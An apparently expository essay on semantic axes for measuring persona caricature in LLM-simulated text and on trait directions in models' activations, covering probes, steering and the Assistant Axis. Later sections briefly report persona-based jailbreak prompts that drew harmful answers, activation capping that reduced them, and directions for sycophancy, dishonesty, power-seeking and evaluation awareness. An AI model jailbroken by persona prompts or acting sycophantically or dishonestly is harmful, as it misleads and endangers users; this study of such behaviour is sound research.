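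Michailidis and colleagues also placed 500 such agents on a simulated social network. With full personas, virtually no agent followed a member of the other party. Removing the lists and the party from the personas brought the share of links between parties much closer to the 21.5 per cent that other researchers have observed among US legislators on Twitter. However, legislators are not typical users, and no version of the personas matched all the real-world figures. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but they report consistent results with three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini. They cite Cheng and colleagues as a starting point but calculate no exaggeration scores, so their findings don't show whether the nonbinary persona would still rank near the top.

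### A persona pole made of laptops

A researcher who finds a high exaggeration score for a persona has to make four assumptions to conclude that the model caricatures that group. These are that the persona pole represents the persona, the topic pole represents the issue, a high score is a fault, and the average fairly describes the outputs.

The poles for men and women include words from reviews of laptops and vacuum cleaners, which casts doubt on the first assumption. Cheng and colleagues point out that the simulated women's comments contain several gender stereotypes but have low exaggeration scores.

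For example, let (1, 0, 0) stand for vacuum cleaners, (0, 1, 0) for funeral clothes and (0, 0, 1) for clichés about women as carers. A comment made up equally of funeral advice and such clichés has the vector (0, 0.71, 0.71). Its exaggeration score is 0.15 on an axis from funerals to vacuum cleaners, but would be 0.5 on an axis from funerals to caring. Even the 0.15 isn't specific to caring, because replacing the clichés with any subject other than funerals or vacuum cleaners, such as the weather, would give the same score.

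This weakens the comparison between personas. The nonbinary pole consists largely of words like "gender" and "identity", so a high score there indicates that GPT-4 kept returning to the speaker's identity. A man's low score mostly indicates that his comments about cars or love did not resemble reviews of electronics. Because the two scores measure different things, we can't infer from them that GPT-4 portrays men more realistically than nonbinary people. The Asian persona's low score needs another explanation, because its seed words do concern identity ("asian", "cultures", "stereotypes").

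The vacuum reviews may themselves be a stereotype, but a stereotype about housework is unlikely to appear in a comment on the Electoral College. A researcher could instead ask the persona to describe itself. This would probably bring out more of the stereotypes, but the description would also differ in format from the forum comments.

Cheng and colleagues write that the pole "does not necessarily reflect a universal notion of the model's representation" of a group. They also warn that a simulation with a low score may still contain stereotypes or be poor in other ways.

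### Vocabulary without a position

The topic pole is meant to represent a meaningful response to the issue, but it mainly captures the words people use to discuss it. For the federal minimum wage, the seed words include "wage", "workers", "businesses", "raising" and "economy". Both supporters and opponents of an increase would use nearly all of them.

As a result, a simulation can misrepresent a group's opinions without scoring high. If GPT-4 made every conservative oppose the increase and every liberal support it, and both groups discussed only wages and prices, their comments would all lie near the topic pole. Real opinion is more divided within each group, so a researcher who used this simulation in place of a survey would get badly wrong results, even though the scores showed no sign of caricature.

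The encoder may not separate the two positions well in any case, since opposites tend to have similar vectors. Reimers and Gurevych got poor results for arguments on an unfamiliar topic. Their test was stricter than telling support from opposition, but the results give little reason to expect a general-purpose encoder to arrange comments by the position they take.

The topic pole can also lean towards one side by accident. The seed words for the Electoral College, the system by which US states elect the president, include "outdated", "popular" and "direct". These words suggest that many of GPT-4's comments for "a person" criticised the system and favoured a direct popular vote. A conservative's comment defending the system because it protects small states would be just as on topic, but it would probably lie a little further from the pole and score slightly higher for exaggeration.

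These objections are less serious for the problem Cheng and colleagues had in mind. Their typical example is a comment on reading guitar music that barely mentions music, and vocabulary is enough to detect that. But claims about opinions need a separate measure. In the 2024 study of persona-steered generation, the exaggeration scores covered only statements judged to agree with the assigned position, so they didn't mix different positions.

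*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) measures position directly. It also uses the term "semantic axes", but its axes order the answers to survey questions, for example from pessimism to optimism about science and technology. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the study checks whether a persona prompt moves the model's answers towards those of the matching human group. It links 88 of its 101 questions to at least one axis. This approach can reveal that a model portrays a group as too optimistic, which a persona–topic axis would miss, but it doesn't measure what the model writes in open-ended comments.

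### When the persona should change the answer

Two of the highest-scoring questions in the interview experiment were about the respondents themselves. They asked which social class respondents would say they belong to and how important it is to them personally to live in a community with a strong sense of community. An 80-year-old who mentions retirement, or a Hispanic person who mentions family traditions, may be giving a good answer to such a question, but the score counts this persona language as exaggeration.

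Cheng and colleagues accept that personas should sometimes change an answer, but argue that the answer should still differ from what the persona would write with no topic. This argument works well for the guitar comments, where the persona language is generic. It works less well when an issue directly concerns the group. The seed words for the Black persona include "race" and "racism", and many debates about removing historic statues are about racism. A thoughtful comment on the statues could use the same words as a generic one about being Black, and the two would get similar scores on the axis.

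We need to know how much persona language real people use. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) starts from this question and uses conversations between people who each have a written profile as the reference for simulated conversations. In one of its tests, a search program reads a profile and tries to find the matching speaker among up to 1,000 others. If the program finds simulated speakers more easily than human ones, the simulation displays the profile too openly, for instance by beginning sentences with "As a teacher, I", and if it finds them less easily, the simulation expresses too little of the profile.

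A simulation therefore loses points for deviating in either direction. For one of their other measures, which tests whether speakers keep a recognisable style, Bao and colleagues use this formula:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\lvert s_{\text{sim}}-s_{\text{human}}\rvert}{s_{\text{human}}}$$

The smallest model in one family had a more recognisable style than the human speakers, so its similarity was only 0.919. Exaggeration could also be measured by distance from the human value. If comments by real people scored 0.3, simulations scoring 0 and 0.6 would be equally far from that value, even though the one scoring 0 would look perfect on the original scale.

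Several of the simulations that Bao and colleagues tested came close to the human results in the search test. One older synthetic collection contained too little persona content, so simulations can fail in that direction as well as by containing too much. The human conversations are also an imperfect reference, because people chatting from a written profile may mention it more often than they would mention their own lives.

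### What the average hides

Cheng and colleagues worry about caricature partly because it presents a group as all alike. The exaggeration score can't detect this because it is an average.

The man's comments illustrate the problem. In the two published examples about cars, he recently bought a Ford Mustang or a Honda Civic, likes the smooth ride and the interior, and highly recommends the car to anyone. In both examples about guitar music, he recently started learning and found the guide or article very helpful. These comments are on topic, but a forum full of them would poorly represent what men write.

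Measuring how alike the texts are requires no additional data. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* takes the cosine distance between every two statements from the same prompt and averages the results. If all $n$ embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between different texts follows directly from the length of their average vector $\bar x$:

$$\text{average cosine}=\frac{n\lVert\bar x\rVert^2-1}{n-1}$$

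For 100 comments, an average vector of length 0.9 means an average cosine of 0.81 between pairs of comments, and a length of 0.6 means 0.35. The exaggeration score discards this information because it uses only the position of $\bar x$ along the axis.

The average cosine should also be compared with a human reference, since comments on one topic will always be somewhat alike. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared chats between language-model agents with human group chats. The agents' messages were significantly more alike than the humans', both between agents and within one agent's messages. The similarity was greatest for debate topics, where one would expect people to disagree. An exaggeration score for such chats could still be low, as long as the agents kept to the subject.

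### A check that could hardly fail

All of the persona–topic axes passed the leave-one-out test, which removes a seed word from its pole and checks that the word is still closer to that pole than to the other. They passed partly because most of the removed word's sentences stay in the pole, and the way Cheng and colleagues choose the seed words makes the test even easier.

To see why, suppose the average persona-only text has the vector (1, 0) and the average topic-only text has (0, 1). If a share $q$ of the sentences containing a seed word come from the persona-only texts and the rest from the topic-only texts, and these sentences are typical of their sets, the word's vector is $(q,\,1-q)$. Suppose also that the rebuilt persona pole is (0.9, 0.1) and the topic pole is (0.1, 0.9). The word is then closer to the persona pole whenever more than half of its sentences come from the persona-only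 texts ($q > 0.5$).

But this is almost exactly how the word became a seed word. The selection method picks words that are clearly more common in the persona-only texts, so $q$ will nearly always be above 0.5 unless the two sets differ greatly in length. A word that occurs in 60 persona-only sentences and 40 topic-only ones passes with a $q$ of 0.6. Real sentences are not all typical of their sets, so individual words could still fail, but a whole axis would probably fail only if the two sets were very similar.

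Antonym axes don't have this advantage, because their words come from a dictionary and their sentences come from Wikipedia, and the two may not agree. The persona–topic axes take their words, sentences and test from the same texts. All of them passed, including the man's axis from love to laptop reviews, so passing can't show that a pole represents its persona.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the seed words for race and gender resemble the stereotypes in an earlier study that Cheng led, which also examined text from language models. This suggests that the lists capture a recurring pattern in such text, but it doesn't show that readers would consider a high-scoring comment a caricature.

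A more demanding test would exaggerate something by a known amount and check whether the measure responds. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) does this for simulated surveys, using a measure of how much the answers differ between countries. It starts with human answers and moves each country's answers $p$ away from the average over countries $\bar p$, or towards it:

$$p^{(\gamma)}=\bar p+\gamma\,(p-\bar p)$$

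A $\gamma$ of 1 leaves the human data unchanged, a smaller value makes the countries more alike, and a larger one exaggerates their differences. With a $\gamma$ of 0.8, the measure fell to 62 per cent of its human value on one survey. With a $\gamma$ of 1.5, it rose to between 231 and 254 per cent on the study's two surveys. A common measure of overall error hardly changed. This exaggeration produced at most 3.9 per cent of the error that language models typically produce, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss it.

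For forum comments, researchers could ask people to write plain, mildly stereotyped and heavily stereotyped versions of the same comment, then check whether the exaggeration scores rank them in that order. The nonbinary axis would have a good chance of passing this test, but the man's axis would probably fail unless the writers chose gadgets as their stereotype.

### No human comments for comparison

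The original study did not use real people's comments, either as a reference or as a test. Cheng and colleagues explain why they avoided the usual comparisons. Asking people whether a simulation is believable is unreliable, because people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. Published survey results are mostly multiple-choice answers, which can't be compared directly with free text, and a model may have memorised them.

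These are good reasons not to rely on believability ratings or old surveys, but researchers could still score human comments on the same axes. They could ask nonbinary people and other people to write about how to dress for a funeral, then average each group's scores. The absolute scores might be odd, because the anchors come from GPT-4 and people write in a different style, but this would affect the difference between the groups less. If nonbinary writers scored 0.05 higher than other writers, while GPT-4's nonbinary comments scored 0.5 higher than its default, that would be strong evidence of exaggeration. If the two differences were similar, the high score would mostly reflect how nonbinary people write.

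Human data also matter when researchers try to fix a simulation. Cheng and colleagues suggest personas with several facets as one way to avoid caricature, and these might well lower the exaggeration score because the model would have more than a single trait to write about. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a language model supplies the extra detail. They started with census attributes such as age, sex, race and state, had models add more attributes and then whole life descriptions, and used the personas to simulate US presidential elections. The more detail the models wrote, the further the simulated votes moved from the real results. In the 2024 simulation with Llama 3.1 70B, the most detailed personas produced a Democratic victory in every state.

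## Axes in a language model's own representations

The exaggeration scores for GPT-4 come from a separate sentence encoder. They are evidence about what GPT-4 writes, but they can't show how it represents nonbinary people internally or whether that representation shaped the comments.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, encountered this gap when they tried to change a model's personality. They steered a DeepSeek model by altering its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer as it processes text, so that its journal entries would express more or less of a trait. They then used an OpenAI encoder to compare the entries with reference texts for each trait. Steering towards openness raised the similarity to the openness texts, but steering away from openness raised it even more. Human evaluations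 clearly confirmed the intended change only 30 per cent of the time for openness, compared with 98 per cent for conscientiousness.

The steering may have failed, or it may have worked and the encoder scored the result wrongly. Courtis and Hu warn that an encoder may score text that discusses openness as if it showed openness. Researchers need the model's own activations or weights to tell which happened. Outside researchers don't have these for GPT-4, so they study models with public weights, such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

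### Axes in the table of word vectors

An axis is easiest to build in a language model's embedding matrix, the table that gives each word piece a vector before the first layer. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline build such axes for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and compare the axis scores with people's ratings.

The embedding table's weights stay the same after training, whereas the model computes activations anew for every text. Each row is therefore a static embedding, so an axis score computed from the table describes the starting point the model uses in every text, not how the model represents a particular mention.

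The human ratings come from a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each word received about 24 ratings on each scale. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline kept the 301 words that have a single entry in the models' tables, and 28 of the 40 scales. They dropped scales that nearly duplicated another scale, had very variable ratings or lacked enough antonym pairs. For each remaining scale $f$, they built an axis from ten pairs of antonyms:

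$$d_f=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}}{\lVert a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}\rVert}$$

Here $a_j^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$ are the table's vectors for the two words in pair $j$. Unlike a plain average of the differences, the formula first scales each difference to length 1, so a pair whose words are far apart counts no more than one whose words are close together. The scaling also makes the axis depend on how the words are paired, since pairing the same twenty words differently changes the lengths that the formula divides by.

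The axis scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The axis therefore accounts for about half of the variation in people's average ratings on the best scales, and less than a tenth on the worst. Whitening the embeddings lowered the average correlation by about 20 per cent. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline argue that this is because people's judgements overlap (soft things also seem kind) and whitening removes the same overlap from the embeddings. But whitening also magnifies noise, which could lower the correlation too.

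Comparing the axes with the survey gives more direct evidence that the overlap is meaningful. Scales that correlate strongly in the survey also tend to have axes that point in similar directions in Gemma 3 12B, and the correlation between the survey correlations and the cosines between axes is 0.76. Many pairs of axes have cosines below 0.05, but many others are between 0.1 and 0.3.

Because the scales overlap, three components account for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance in scores across the 28 scales, compared with 11 per cent if the scales were independent and equally variable. A stricter comparison would use 28 axes between unrelated words, because a few dominant dimensions in the embeddings could make scores on almost any axes correlate.

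The three components partly match Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity. In all three Gemma models, the strongest component is closest to bad–good. The second is closest to blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and reflects vibrancy more than potency. The third roughly matches activity, and its main scales include excited–calm and fast–slow. Like Osgood's factors, these components summarise scores on chosen scales, so they don't capture everything in a word's vector.

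### Moving a word and asking about it

To test whether the model's answers depend on these positions, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline changed individual rows of the table. They asked the model, for example, whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and supplied the start of an answer, up to the point of choice. They compared the probabilities of the two words, scaled to add up to 1, and averaged the results over ten pairs of antonyms, each presented in both orders.

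Next, they moved the vector for "winter" along a different axis, such as ugly–beautiful, and asked again. If $w$ is the word's vector and $\hat d$ is the axis scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$w'=\lVert w\rVert\,\frac{w+0.35\,\lVert w\rVert\,\hat d}{\big\lVert\, w+0.35\,\lVert w\rVert\,\hat d\,\big\rVert}$$

The shift is 35 per cent as long as the word's vector, and the fraction scales the shifted vector back to the original length. Preliminary tests suggested that a shift of this size leaves the model coherent and preserves the word's basic meaning.

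Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across all pairs of axes, this side effect grew with the cosine between them. It was largest in the smallest model, averaging about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes. The two larger Gemma models showed the same pattern, as did Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, although the relationship was weaker there.

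Part of this result follows from geometry. Suppose "winter" starts at right angles to both axes, and the axes have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. The shift raises its score on ugly–beautiful from 0 to 0.33, which necessarily raises its score on cruel–kind to about 0.10. The experiment adds evidence that the model's answers change with the word's position on the axes. The shift is always the same length, which serves as a control. If the answers changed only because the shift damaged the word's vector, the side effects should not depend on the angle between the axes.

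The finding matters for steering, because other researchers had mostly treated its side effects as an accident of superposition. In superposition, a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap slightly. One remedy is to whiten the space first, which makes the directions more independent. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline object that if kindness and beauty also overlap in people's minds, separating them may distort both concepts. Whether to remove the overlap depends on the purpose. A faithful measure of associations should keep it, but an engineer who wants to change only one property has good reason to remove it.

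The questions are directly about the antonyms, so the experiment doesn't show that the same axes affect what the model writes in, say, a story about winter. It also doesn't show what happens to the axes in later layers.

### Antonyms that cosine doesn't separate

The vectors in later layers may contain a distinction that barely affects cosine similarity. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for such a distinction between synonyms and antonyms in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. The four relations were synonyms, antonyms, a word and a more general one ("dog" and "animal"), and a word and a more specific one ("dog" and "beagle").

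They placed each pair in neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected", averaged the activations over the sentence, and trained a probe on the result. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. This one had to choose among the four relations and "unrelated", so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy across layers was:

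| Word pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Synonyms | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

In Llama's best layer, the probe identified 98 per cent of the antonym pairs. But in the middle layers of all three models, the average cosine similarity between paired words was nearly the same for every type of pair compared.

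Both results can be true. For example, the vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.995, but a probe that uses only the second number separates them perfectly. Dimensions with large values affect cosine the most, while a probe can learn to ignore them when they don't help. A semantic axis lies between the two, because it uses one direction but doesn't learn which direction works best.

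However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the probe received z-scored activations for sentences that contained both words, whereas Diera and Scherp measured cosine between the words without the sentences and mention no correction to the cosine. A few dominant dimensions may therefore account for much of the uniformity. The result is good evidence against using raw cosine to tell antonyms from synonyms, but it doesn't show that an axis between z-scored poles would fail.

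### Stereotypes in different layers

Axes built from words can also describe how a model represents groups of people. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models on warmth and competence, the two main dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes. The words for each pole came from a psychological dictionary, such as "friendliness" for the warm pole and "insincere" for the cold one. A language model, instructed to avoid names and gendered pronouns, wrote the sentences for these words. Schuster and colleagues then compared 100 typically female and 100 typically male first names, using neutral sentences such as "This is Mary".

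Female names were relatively closer to warmth in all twelve models, and male names were closer to competence in most of them. In GPT-Neo, female names were closer to both qualities, and in OLMo the difference in competence was not significant. The results for words such as "woman" and "uncle" were less clear, partly because there were only nine such words for each gender.

Schuster and colleagues use the SensePOLAR method, so their numbers are ratings that depend on both axes together, not cosines. To check them, they tested whether other words from the dictionary fell on the correct side of 0. Accuracy for competence was 0.67 in GPT-2 and 0.33 in GPT-Neo. About 67 per cent of the test words belong to the competent end, so we would expect these results if nearly all the words fell above 0 in GPT-2 and below 0 in GPT-Neo. Such a shift is the constant offset that makes 0 an unreliable midpoint.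 With the average rating as the cut-off, GPT-Neo's accuracy rose to 0.71, slightly better than calling every word competent.

For the main profiles, Schuster and colleagues average each word's vectors over all layers, including the embedding lookup table. They also report layer-by-layer results for four models. The direction of the gender difference was mostly consistent across layers, but it was sometimes reversed in the first and last ones. Averaging hides such reversals and gives more weight to layers with longer vectors.

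The usual alternative is to choose a single layer. In *TOPol*, Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025) fed 9,986 Amazon reviews through Gemma 3 4B and trained probes to distinguish reviews with one or two stars from those with four or five. Accuracy was 0.815 at the embedding layer and stayed between about 0.93 and 0.96 from layer 10 onwards. They chose layer 16, where accuracy was 0.957, and built a sentiment axis for each topic by subtracting the average vector of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones.

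Probe accuracy is so similar across more than twenty layers that it gives little reason to prefer one of them. Gomez and colleagues also measured how far apart an axis places its two groups of reviews, relative to the spread within each group. This separation peaked between layers 20 and 34 for most of the sentiment axes, well after the layer selected using the probe.

They then searched each topic for other ways to divide the reviews in two without using the star ratings. They found 106 reproducible axes that were nearly unrelated to sentiment, such as one separating reviews of computer equipment from reviews of audio equipment. Most of these axes peaked in early layers, often 2, 4 or 6. A researcher who reads only layer 16 could conclude that the model barely represents a distinction that is clear in other layers.

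A fixed layer can also make different axes look alike. Gomez and colleagues compared all 543 reproducible axes at layer 16 and found that one direction accounted for 91.9 per cent of their variance. But when each axis was taken from its own layer, each topic had between 33 and 45 axes at right angles to one another. They attribute the similarity at layer 16 to evaluating every axis at a layer chosen for sentiment. One very large dimension in that layer, like those in GPT-2 and BERT, could also contribute. Either way, reporting scores for several layers is safer than choosing one, and a researcher who does choose one should use data that are not part of the final test.

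### Directions built from contrasting prompts

Opposed words are not the only way to make poles. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which contrast a model's activations under opposed instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their approach for seven traits relevant to education:

1. Write five versions of an instruction that encourages a trait and of one that encourages its opposite.
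2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Keep only the answers that another language model rates at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.
4. At each layer, subtract the average activation for the opposite from the average activation for the trait.

This axis uses the same subtraction as a word-pole axis, but its poles come from the model's own answers instead of words chosen by a researcher. It also picks up any unintended differences between the two sets of answers. If the answers for an enthusiastic persona are longer and full of exclamation marks, the axis will partly measure length and punctuation.

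In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built directions in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B from 275 roles, ranging from "lawyer" and "gamer" to "ghost" and "hive". For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the words of the answers, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

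The main direction of variation among these vectors was similar in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default persona, the helpful Assistant, lay near the evaluators' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the edge, compared with at least 0.27 on each of the next nine directions.

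Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. In the middle layer, it had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the main direction of variation. Lu and colleagues recommend using the subtraction for other models because the main direction may not always concern the Assistant.

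Only one end of this axis has a clear meaning. The other end is an average over characters as different as lawyers, ghosts and hives. When Lu and colleagues steered three models towards it, Qwen often invented a human life with a birthplace and years of experience, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma became mystical and poetic. A low score therefore shows the model has moved away from its default, but not which character it has moved towards.

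Lu and colleagues' score also differs from an axis score because it is the dot product of the activation with the axis rather than their cosine, so it grows with the length of the activation.

Because the activations come from the model that generates the text, researchers can follow the score during a conversation. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message, converted to a vector by a separate encoder, explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's next position, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far it moved from its previous one. Drift therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written.

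### How much the prompts matter

A direction built from prompts depends on the choice of prompts, just as a word-pole axis depends on the choice of seed words. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) builds seven trait directions, each from five positive and five negative instructions. Rebuilding the directions from random sets of three instructions per side gave an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals and a minimum of 0.68. Rebuilding them after GPT-4.1 had reworded all the instructions gave an average of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen.

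These tests are mild because the rewordings had to preserve the behaviour and its intensity. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions built from distinct framings of one concept, a model's awareness that someone is evaluating it. Two directions from different framings were far less aligned than two built from the same framing on separate halves of the data. A direction can therefore be highly reproducible and still be specific to one framing. The paper recommends using many prompts, reporting the result for each, and including a control direction built from prompts without relevant content.

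*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that methods called "difference of means" can also differ in what they subtract. It averages differences over about 50 pairs of prompts, taking the activation at the last word piece of each prompt, before the model has written anything. Another method it cites uses a single pair. Lu and colleagues average activations over the whole answer, so their axis also reflects what the model wrote. Two studies of a "sycophancy" direction may therefore have measured rather different things.

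Directions for different traits can also overlap. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) keeps only three of nine candidate traits, "sycophantic", "evil" and "dishonest", as approximately independent. If a model's activations move along a direction for dishonesty, a researcher should check whether they move as far along directions for related traits.

### Present, along this direction, or used

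The claim that a language model "represents" whether a text is formal could mean that the information is present in the activations, that it lies along a particular axis, or that the model uses that information when it writes.

These claims can come apart even with two dimensions. Let formal texts have the activation (1, 1) and casual texts (−1, −1), and suppose the next layer reads only the first number. The axis (0, 1) separates the two kinds of text perfectly, so the information is present and lies along that axis. But changing the second number has no effect on what the model writes. Each claim needs its own control:

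| Claim | Evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | a probe predicts it in new texts | the same probe on random labels or superficial cues |
| It lies along this axis | scores on the axis match ratings or labels | axes with shuffled poles |
| The model uses it | changing the activation changes the output | an equally large change in a random direction |

A probe can succeed by memorising words. Researchers check for this with a control task, which gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If the same kind of probe predicts the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Diera and Scherp reduced the risk differently, by keeping the words in the test pairs out of the training pairs. Their probe could still use patterns other than memorised words. Many antonyms differ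 by a prefix, as "happy" and "unhappy" do, so the probe may have recognised some pairs partly from their form. Testing a probe that receives only the spelling of the words would show how accurate a probe can be from spelling alone.

They also found another shortcut by swapping the two words in a pair. If a probe detects which word is more general, the swap should reverse its answer. On pairs that went from a general word to a more specific one, the probe's accuracy with Llama was 0.89 in the original order but 0.65 when they swapped the words and the expected label. The probe must have relied partly on something other than which word was more general.

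A researcher's axis has to do better than similar axes without the intended meaning. A successful probe isn't enough to show that the axis is the right one, because a probe can combine many directions. With ten pairs of antonyms, a researcher can swap the two words within any of the pairs, which gives 1,024 possible axes. If the original agrees with human ratings better than nearly all the others, it evidently matters which word in each pair goes at which pole.

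Shuffled axes are a better control than random vectors because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even a meaningless split along a dominant direction could be reproducible. Gomez and colleagues require a cosine of 0.6 between axes from two halves of the data, which they point out is strict compared with the average absolute cosine of about 0.02 between two random directions in 2,560 dimensions. They leave tests with random or shuffled directions to future work.

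An axis can also capture the intended meaning without pointing in the expected direction. *TOPol* compared each axis's cosine with the star-rating axis to the difference in sentiment that a separate classifier found between the axis's two groups of reviews. The two measures correlated at only 0.243, so one accounts for less than 6 per cent of the variance in the other. The angle to a known axis is therefore a poor guide to what a new axis measures.

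To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline did this for single words, and Lu and colleagues did it for whole answers. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. These prompts drew harmful answers between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the models received the harmful questions alone. Steering the activations towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers.

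Adding a large vector at every step shows that the model can respond to a direction, but its activations may never move that far on their own. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the score falls below a limit $\tau$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

Suppose the axis is $v=(1,0)$ and the lower limit is 3. An activation of (5, 2) stays the same, while (1, 2) becomes (3, 2). Capping activations at several layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. This is stronger evidence that shifts in the models' own activations along the axis contribute to harmful answers. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and limits by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

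By contrast, a correlation between the score and later behaviour is weak evidence that the model uses the axis. When the first turn of a conversation assigned a role, the model's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn. But the role was still in the conversation, and could have caused both the position and the harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often.

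The choice of which output to observe also matters. Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They picked the features that their probe weighted most heavily and added them to activations for unrelated pairs. In Llama, the share of pairs that the probe labelled as antonyms rose by 79 percentage points. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. But changing a probe's most heavily weighted inputs is likely to change the probe's output, whether or not the language model uses those inputs. Diera and Scherp therefore make no claim about the words the model would produce.

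A direction that works on average may still fail in many cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more reliable for behaviours where contrasting prompts produce larger differences in activations. Subtracting two averages yields a direction even when the individual differences are small and point in many different ways.

The same methods could test whether a persona dominates a model's comments. A researcher could build a direction in an open model from comments by "a nonbinary person" and "a person" on many topics, then cap activations along it while the model writes about funeral clothes. If the comments then contained more advice about clothes, and capping random directions by a similar amount had no such effect, the persona representation had probably been reducing how much the model wrote about the topic.
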